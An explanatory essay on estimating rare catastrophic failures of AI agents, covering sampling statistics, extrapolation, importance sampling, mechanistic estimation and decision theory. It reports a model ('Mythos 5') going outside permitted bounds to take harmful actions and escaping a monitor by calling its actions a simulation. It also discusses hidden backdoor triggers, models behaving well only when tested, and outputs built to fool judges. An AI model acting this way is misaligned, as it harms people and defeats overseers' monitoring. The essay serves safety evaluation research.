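Broader tests did not reveal the problem either. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model's behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". After the incidents, it built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had looked similar on average, but they behaved very differently in this kind of situation.

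These percentages don't predict how often the model would cause harm in practice, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar situations arise in real use. A failure rate of 82% adds little to the overall risk if such situations make up one task in 10 million, but a great deal if they make up one in 1,000.

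None of the incidents met a standard for catastrophe such as the FAA's threshold of two deaths, so a count of catastrophes would have been zero. A frequency–severity curve would at least have included them as moderately severe events. This is a good reason to collect data on harm well below the catastrophic threshold, although moderate incidents may have different causes from the worst ones.

The incidents also show a problem with estimating the chance of an attempt separately from the chance that it succeeds. When Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have noticed the attacks, its new system for blocking dangerous actions caught them reliably. But a system that reviews actions afterwards flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model described everything as a simulation in its written reasoning. With that reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%.

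The same faulty reasoning can thus make a harmful action both more likely and harder to detect. Suppose a model attempts something harmful on one task in 10,000, and its monitor normally misses one harmful action in 100. Multiplying these figures gives one undetected attempt per million tasks. But if the reasoning behind the attempts causes the monitor to miss 90% of them, the true figure is 90 per million. The FAA addresses this problem in aircraft design by counting two failures as one unless the designers can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic.

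## Estimating failures that testing has not shown

The failure rates of agents A and B were assumptions. Evaluators have to estimate a real agent's failure rates, often from tests in which the worst failure never happened.

Suppose an agent completes n independent tests without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is 2.996/n, and lower for any higher rate. A clean run therefore supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that

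failure rate < 3/n (approximately)

| Tests without a failure | Failure rates they rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 3 million | Above one in a million |
| 3 billion | Above one in a billion |

Three million ten-minute tests would take 57 years of running time, and three billion would take 57,000 years, although many tests could run at once. An agent also needs a true failure rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing every test. Agent B, which fails on one task in a million, has a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. An agent with a tenth of B's failure rate would still fail at least once in about 26% of such runs.

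### Estimates from a clean test

Suppose B completes 1,000 tests without failing, as it nearly always would. Its mean loss, CVaR and maximum loss in these tests are all 0. The table compares these figures with the highest values that the tests can't rule out at 95% confidence, if the testers know that B can't lose more than 10,000 units on a task.

| Measure | Estimate from the test | Upper limit | True value |
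|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0 | 30 | 0.01 |
| 1% CVaR | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |
| One-in-a-million CVaR | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Maximum loss | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The upper limit on the mean is 0.003 × 10,000, and dividing it by the tail fraction gives the limit on the 1% CVaR. The last two limits equal the largest loss the testers assumed, so the test did not lower them. If nobody can name a largest possible loss, a clean test puts no upper limit on any of these measures.

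Showing that B has a lower mean loss than A would take about 300,000 clean tests, while a few hundred tests would measure A's mean reasonably well. If some of the n tests record losses, the 3/n rule still lets testers be 95% confident that the chance of a loss larger than any so far is below 3/n, but the tests do not show how large such a loss could be.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

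A pass-or-fail test discards useful information, because a model that answered a query safely might have answered it harmfully on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that a given query produces a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of queries.

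Their approach relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. For a wide range of distributions, the extremes follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and forecast in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
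3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least as high as each one. The fifth highest of 1,000, for example, has a share of 0.5%.
4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01% and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. The value of −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91 between these points, a factor of 0.75. (The real method fits the line to ten points instead of two.)

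| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The main experiments used machine-written queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful text rather than any harmful answer. They compared their forecasts, which use only the ten highest scores, with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries.

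Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The next table covers a wider range of test sizes for the first quantity and tests of 1,000 queries for the other two. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of 2 means it was wrong by a factor of 100.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, log-normal method |
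|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

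Two further experiments were closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17, although the quantities were larger and easier to measure. In the other, they used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, to forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, their forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. A model's answers to such questions may not reliably predict what it would do as an agent.

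The forecasts covered sets of queries at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. A popular model answers billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but running enough queries to check would be impractical.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Extrapolation depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones takes many samples. The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues required 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Here are the results for all five models.

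| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model takes the likeliest next word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the best result is not very reassuring. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 samples for about 82% of the requests, but by the 3/n rule, this only shows that the chance of a harmful answer to each of those requests is probably below 0.03% per sample.

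Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established method for studying rare events. They sample from a distribution in which the event is common, then correct for the difference. Here that distribution comes from a modified copy of the model that is more willing to give harmful answers but otherwise stays fairly close to the original. They draw k answers from the copy and calculate

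estimated chance of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × (original model's probability of x / copy's probability of x)

where x is an answer and h(x) is 1 if another model, acting as a judge, considers it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the copy gives it with probability 0.5. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Five hundred samples from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

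The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattering agreement and invented facts in response to innocent questions. Its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 brute-force samples contained no harmful answer, so it supports the method only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. Even in that range, the brute-force estimates are imprecise. An estimate of one in 1,000 from 10,000 samples has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues also report far smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion, that no practical amount of sampling could confirm.

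Importance sampling can also miss a type of harm that the copy rarely produces. Suppose the original model gives harmful answer X once in 10,000 attempts and harmful answer Y once in 1,000, while the copy gives X half the time but Y only once in a million. The estimate is still right on average, because each Y has a weight of 1,000. But 500 samples from the copy will almost certainly not include Y, and the estimate will then be about 0.0001 instead of 0.0011. A developer who assumed that the original model could fail only as the copy does would miss most of the risk.

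An accurate estimate for one query may be a poor guide to the risk from a slightly different query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

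They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the rest. They measured the share of requests whose chance of harm exceeded a threshold, then calculated the chance of meeting at least one such request in the same way as agent B's chance of at least one catastrophe. The forecasts were close to the actual results, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers split the requests at random, so most of those in the second group were rewordings of requests in the first.

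### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Sampling from a modified model still requires finding harmful outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) compared that approach with methods that use a model's internal calculations to estimate the probability of an output nobody has seen.

Wu and Hilton studied three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as fragments of computer code or lists of English words. The model always chose its highest-scoring next token, and the aim was to estimate how often it would choose a particular rare token. Wu and Hilton selected tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so with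 plain sampling the rare token would usually never appear.

| Method | How it works | Needs an input that produces the rare token? |
|---|---|---|
| Token-gradient importance sampling | Favours input tokens that tend to raise the rare token's score, treating each position separately | Yes |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | Changes the input one token at a time, favouring inputs that give the rare token a high score | Yes |
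| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines them | No |
| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score | No |

Quadratic logit decomposition is the most interesting of these for safety because it can give a positive estimate even if none of the real inputs produced the rare token. It records the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the model scores the tokens. It then splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent, so that any first part could have occurred with any second part. With 65,000 records there are more than four billion combinations, and the method calculates what share of them would produce the rare token.

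Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a formula that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

penalty = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits safety work, where underestimates are more dangerous.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The token-gradient method worked best on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact in more complicated ways in larger models. Wu and Hilton improved each method's estimates by correcting them with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they already knew. Developers would not be able to make this correction in practice.

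Importance sampling performed best in these experiments, but it can't work when nobody can find an input that produces the output in question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A dangerous output with a trigger that is hard to find could pose a similar problem, so they remain interested in methods that do not search for examples.

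### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turned this interest into a more precise goal. The plan begins with a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Researchers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output from the model's structure and train the model to reduce that probability.

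For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million. Multiplying the separate estimates requires independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

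The center's "matching sampling principle" conjectures that an estimate based on structure can always be at least as good as one based on sampling. Suppose sampling runs the model N times and averages the results. For any model, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the model itself, that allows an estimate with about the same amount of computing and

average squared error ≤ variance of the model's output / N

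A method that only matched the accuracy of sampling would still be too inaccurate for rare failures. For a one-in-a-million event and 10,000 runs, this bound allows a typical error of one in 100,000, ten times the event's probability. The center hopes that a method able to match sampling on every model would do far better on trained models, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

The estimates also have to be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the main idea as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis of a program predicts an average output of 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampling estimate would be 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate would count those 100 inputs as 1 and every other input as 0 until there was an explanation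 of why the program gives 1. This is sensible for a model that might behave well only when people are watching, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

### Progress by late 2026

The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any input. They describe the activations in the first layer by their averages, correlations and some more complicated statistics, calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and continue until they reach the output.

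For networks with a fixed number of layers, they prove that their best method eventually beats sampling as the layers get wider. For a given accuracy, it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In experiments with layers 256 units wide, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

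The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 random samples would take. If none of those samples exceeded the threshold, the 3/n rule would only rule out probabilities above about one in 1,900. The new method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives for probabilities nearly 100 times smaller.

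However, these networks had random, untrained weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that the method starts from bell-curve approximations and corrects for the simplest departures from them. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. Frontier language models have many billions of parameters, but according to the center's *AlgZoo*, matching sampling on a trained network with just 432 would be a major research breakthrough.

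The center also ran a public contest to estimate the outputs of random networks. Its second phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). One entry in the first phase, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. But it used the same carefully chosen set of inputs for every network, so its score is better evidence for efficient sampling than for understanding a network's structure.

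Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass human researchers. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he considers it very likely that explanations of trained networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical.

### Three versions of agent B

Each method suits a different kind of failure. Agent B's one-in-a-million error could arise in at least three ways.

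| Source of the risk | Plain testing | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tiny chance on every task | Needs about three million clean tests | Little help, because no query is riskier than the others | Well suited, if the less safe copy fails in the same way |
| A much higher chance in some unusual situations, with milder risks in similar ones | Likely to miss the worst situations | Well suited | Measures the risk of each query that testers try |
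| Certain failure after one rare trigger, and no risk otherwise | Misses it unless a test contains the trigger | Misses it, because the other queries give no warning | Misses it unless a query contains the trigger |

Importance sampling and extrapolation work well together, since importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities that extrapolation needs. Estimates from a model's internals could in principle cover all three cases, but at present they work only for small or random networks and very simple definitions of failure.

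### A judge that can be wrong

All these methods need a way to recognise a failure. Wu and Hilton could define failure exactly, as the output of a particular token, but real catastrophes can't be defined that way. Developers usually rely on another language model to judge the outputs.

Even a very accurate judge can greatly overestimate the rate of rare failures. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in a million, and the judge catches every one but also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. In 10 million answers, it will flag about 1,010, of which only ten are harmful, so the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. People could correct the estimate by reviewing the flagged answers, if they can recognise the harm themselves.

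Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody knows which answers to review. If the judge misses 90% of harmful answers, every estimate will be ten times too low, and more samples will make people more confident in the wrong figure. Importance sampling has the same error, since it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, not how often harm occurs. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that evade the judge. The Alignment Research Center has the same concern about its catastrophe detector. Training a model to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe would also reward it for finding outputs that fool the detector.

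### Test queries and real use

The 3/n rule applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose an agent always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 10 million test queries but one in 1,000 queries in use. Three million test queries would probably show no failures, but the agent would then fail about 1,000 times in its first million queries in use.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. They suggest collecting queries from a small trial release, but acknowledge that users may adapt to a model and that attackers will look for queries that work. An attacker who finds a wording like the riskiest one for Phi-4 can use it every time. In that case, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability would be more useful than an average over all queries, but only if the attacker's queries resemble the tested ones.

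A better understanding of the model would not remove this problem entirely, because no analysis of the model can reveal how often people will ask it for medical advice next year. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that researchers will have to learn such facts from data, but argues that this is safer than learning about the model from samples, because training may have shaped the model to deceive people and most of the data has not been shaped that way. That argument is weaker for agents that mainly read text written by other AI systems.

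### Hidden triggers

A trigger can make a failure nearly impossible to find by random testing. Suppose an agent misbehaves only after reading a particular string of 12 letters. There are about 95 million billion possible strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 3,000 years. Somebody who knew the string could set off the failure immediately. An ordinary trigger, such as a date after the model's release, can also be absent from the tests.

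Extrapolation depends on warning signs in the tested queries, and there are none if the model fails only when a query contains a trigger that testing missed. If every query without the trigger has an elicitation probability of zero, the ten highest scores contain no information about queries with the trigger. Importance sampling makes harmful answers to a given query more common in the sample, but it does not add the trigger to the query.

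Examining the finished model may not be enough either. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code except its output for each input. If a trigger for harmful behavior were hidden this way, inspecting the weights would not reveal it. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to follow the model throughout training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

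*ARC's research agenda* (2026) summarises a harder case raised by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center. A model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of a huge number that nobody can yet factorise. Testers could not write that input even if they knew about the trigger. The factors are so unlikely to appear in a random input that even a perfectly accurate estimate of the probability of catastrophe would look reassuring, yet they could become public years later. The probability of catastrophe on today's inputs is then the wrong quantity to estimate.

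### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more clean tests need not justify more confidence in its safety. Suppose developers initially think there is a 1% chance that a model is deceptive. If a deceptive model always recognises tests and behaves well in them, it will pass as reliably as a sound one, so the chance will still be 1% after a billion clean tests. If it instead fails one test in 1,000 on average, it has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. Passing them all would then reduce the chance that the model is deceptive to about 0.05%.

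Christiano says that current AI systems are fully aware when people are evaluating them, but gives no data. Recognizing an evaluation does not always make a model look safer. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took harmful actions while believing that at least part of the situation was fake, so the exercises could overstate how dangerous it would be in a situation it considered real.

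More realistic tests can help, particularly ones that replay real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. But it is much harder to stage a convincing opportunity to seize control of a company's computers. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* argues for studying a model's internals partly because a highly intelligent system may not fall for such traps.

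Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter after release. Some of those inputs would look like real use to a deceptive model, and a method for estimating very small probabilities might detect how it would behave on them. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a harmless model could almost never meet it by accident. Otherwise, the estimate would mostly reflect random mistakes on strange inputs. Nobody has tried this on a deceptive model, and it would require accurate estimates for large trained networks, which no current method can provide.

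## Choosing a measure for advanced AI

The measures rank agents A and B differently. A loses 1 unit on a tenth of its tasks, B loses 10,000 units on one task in a million, and only B's error is irreversible. The last column shows how large the loss from B's error would have to be for each measure to rank B as the worse agent.

| Measure, per task | A | B | Better agent | B becomes worse if its error costs |
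|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.1 | 0.01 | B | More than 100,000 |
| Expected regret, losses capped at 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | B | Never |
| Expected regret divided by each agent's own range | 0.1 | 0.000001 | B | Never |
| VaR, worst 1% | 1 | 0 | B | Never |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 0.1 | B | More than 100,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 1 | Tie | More than 10,000 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 | A | More than 1,000 |
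| CVaR, worst one in a million | 1 | 10,000 | A | More than 1 |
| Half mean, half 1% CVaR | 0.55 | 0.505 | B | More than about 10,900 |
| Maximum loss or regret | 1 | 10,000 | A | More than 1 |
| Probability of an irreversible loss of 10,000 or more | 0 | One in a million | A | 10,000 or more |

B has a worse mean only if the loss from the catastrophe exceeds 100,000 units. For tail fractions between one in a million and 10%, B has a worse CVaR only if the loss exceeds a million units multiplied by the tail fraction.

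### The case for the mean

Judging options by their average outcome can look careless because it ignores how widely the outcomes vary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares three bets. The first is a coin toss that wins 10 units or loses 1. The second is a coin toss that wins or loses about a million units. The third is a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5.5 million units, which otherwise loses 1. All three are worth about 4.5 units on average, but most people would care a great deal which one they had to take.

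The best defence of the mean is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to anyone whose choices between gambles meet four conditions:

- They can compare any two gambles.
- If they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- If Y is better than Z but worse than X, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. This is continuity, and it means that no outcome is infinitely bad.
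- If they prefer X to Y, they also prefer a 1% chance of X to a 1% chance of Y when the other 99% is the same. The same goes for any other percentage above zero. This is independence.

Such a person chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the principal thinks that losing 1 unit for certain is as bad as a one-in-10,000 chance of B's catastrophe. In this theory, that is what it means for the catastrophe to be a loss of 10,000 units. By independence, a 1% chance of losing 1 unit is as bad as a 1% chance of facing that gamble. That is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the risk B poses on each task. A has a 10% chance of losing 1 unit, which is worse than a 1% chance, so A is the worse agent. To avoid this conclusion, the principal would have to reject one of the conditions or change the figure of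 10,000.

The principal's figure of 10,000 units for the catastrophe already reflects how much they fear it, so extra caution about the tail would count that fear twice. The 0.1% CVaR makes B ten times worse than A. The mean would do the same if the figure were a million, so using the CVaR would give a principal who said 10,000 a decision suited to someone who said a million.

This argument works only if the losses are utilities in the theorem's sense. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) notes that many economists use "utility" for whatever numbers represent a person's choices between gambles, so those numbers already reflect the person's attitude to risk. Designers of AI systems usually use the word for a score of how well an outcome meets a goal. They aim to maximise the average score, but the theorem gives no reason to average scores of that kind.

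An agent can be risk-averse about money and still maximise expected utility if each extra dollar matters less to it than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) discusses agents that would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. An agent with a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w) for w dollars would make this choice, because the $40 has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.32.

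Few of the losses that AI developers measure are utilities in the required sense. A reward model, for example, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, so its scores don't show how much risk of disaster people would accept.

Clatterbuck and colleagues mention another common defence, that people who follow the average do better in the long run. This defence works for errors like A's, but after B's error there may be no later tasks to make up for it.

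### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Many people's choices violate independence. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both times, the choice is whether to give up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and the outcome for the remaining 89% is the same under either option. No set of utilities can therefore make both preferences maximize expected utility.

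Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that people who choose this way can be rational. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, lets people decide how much weight to give worse outcomes. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, a gamble is worth

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements. In Buchak's example, a job at a risky start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull but stable job has 4. With r(p) = p², the start-up job is worth 3.10, so the stable job is better.

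The same curve still ranks A as worse than B. It gives A a value of −1 + 0.9² = −0.19, and B a value of −10,000 + 0.999999² × 10,000, or about −0.02. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare loss, which isn't enough to reverse the ranking when the averages differ by a factor of ten. With r(p) = pᵏ, B becomes the worse agent only if k is above about 100.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, tentatively suggests that it is reasonable to give the worse half of outcomes at most about five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds to a k of about 2.5. By this standard, it would be unreasonable to consider only the worst outcome, or to use only a 1% CVaR, which gives no weight to the best 99% of outcomes. Buchak's theory thus supports some extra weight on the tail, but far less than a CVaR with a small tail fraction gives it.

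This moderate caution matters when the averages are close. Buchak compares two climate policies. Allowing unlimited emissions gives future people a 5% chance of losing 10,000 units and a 95% chance of gaining 500. Limiting emissions gives them a 1% chance of losing 10,000 and otherwise no gain or loss. The averages are −25 for unlimited emissions and −100 for limited emissions, which favours unlimited emissions. With k = 2.5, the values are about −764 and −248, which favours limiting them.

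Buchak also argues that when people choose for others whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a driver whose back seat belts don't work needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to make them late by repairing the belts first. This principle is relevant to AI developers, who can't ask everyone their systems might harm.

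One objection to Buchak's theory is that people who weight risks this way could accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Buchak denies that this makes them irrational. Another is that ordinary expected utility can represent the same choices if the description of each outcome includes the risk taken to reach it. Buchak argues that the theory does more than relabel outcomes, and proves that a unique risk curve can represent preferences that meet weaker conditions than those of expected utility. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak still considers people who maximise expected utility rational. The theory therefore allows a principal to be more cautious but doesn't require it.

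Applying it to future people is harder. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that no one knows how to combine people's attitudes when a decision affects how many people will exist. Some philosophers have argued that strong caution could favour hastening human extinction, since extinction would rule out much worse futures. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) replies that reducing the risk of those futures directly might be better.

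### When the probability is unknown

Expected utility also needs a probability for each outcome. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, consider expected utility to be of limited value for climate policy because much of the uncertainty is hard to express in probabilities. AI developers have the same problem with failures they have never seen.

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler set out conditions under which a person chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions is highest. They weakened the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is preferred, so that it applies only when the third option has a certain result. They also added a condition that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic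 agent follows a similar rule.

Suppose agent X has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe if one theory is true and no chance if another is true, while agent Y has the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a 0.1% chance under either theory. This halves the worst-case chance for somebody who refuses to assign probabilities to the theories. Somebody who thinks the theories are equally likely gains nothing from the toss, because they already put each agent's overall chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1%.

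Now suppose testers know A's failure rate but know only that B's is between one in 10 million and one in 10,000. B's expected regret is then between 0.001 and 1 unit. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the higher value, 1 unit, which is ten times A's expected regret. B would be better under this rule only if the testers could rule out failure rates above one in 100,000.

The theorem doesn't show which probabilities belong in the set. If the set contains every possible probability, the rule simply compares options by their maximum loss. Chambers and Melkonyan (2016), in *Ambiguity, Reasoned Determination, and Climate-Change Policy*, compare this rule with one that prefers an option only if it is better under every probability in the set. They show that the two rules can give opposite recommendations even if everyone agrees about attitudes to risk and how much is unknown. In the example, neither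 A nor B is better under every probability. A company that already used B and switched only to an option that was better under every probability would therefore keep B, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would replace it with A.

### When expected loss has no limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, suggests that an extra rule for unknown probabilities may be unnecessary, because ordinary expected utility can already respond to them very strongly. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns future consumption after subtracting the damage from climate change. The argument has three steps:

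1. Growth in consumption follows a distribution such as a bell curve, but people have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. They can never rule out a very wide curve.
2. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a heavy tail. The chance of a fall of size x, on a logarithmic scale, shrinks like a power of x.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, and its value grows exponentially with x. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power.

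Suppose the chance shrinks like 1/x¹⁰ and the value grows like eˣ. Their product is about 0.000002 when x is 10, 0.02 when x is 30 and 53,000 when x is 50. More observations raise the exponent in the first term. With 1/x²⁰, the product is negligible when x is 50 but about 2,700 when x is 100. In both cases the total over all values of x is infinite, so people should be willing to give up any amount now for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption.

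Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If they value a life at 100 years' consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and a value ten times higher lowers it to 0.1%. The answer is finite, but it depends on a number that nobody knows well. B's expected regret has the same weakness. If the largest possible loss could be anywhere from 10,000 to 10 billion units, B's expected regret could range from 0.01 to 10,000.

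*On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* sorts criticisms of the theorem into three groups. Some critics doubt that the theorem is relevant to comparing policies, some question the heavy tail, and some question the utility function. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, raises all three objections.

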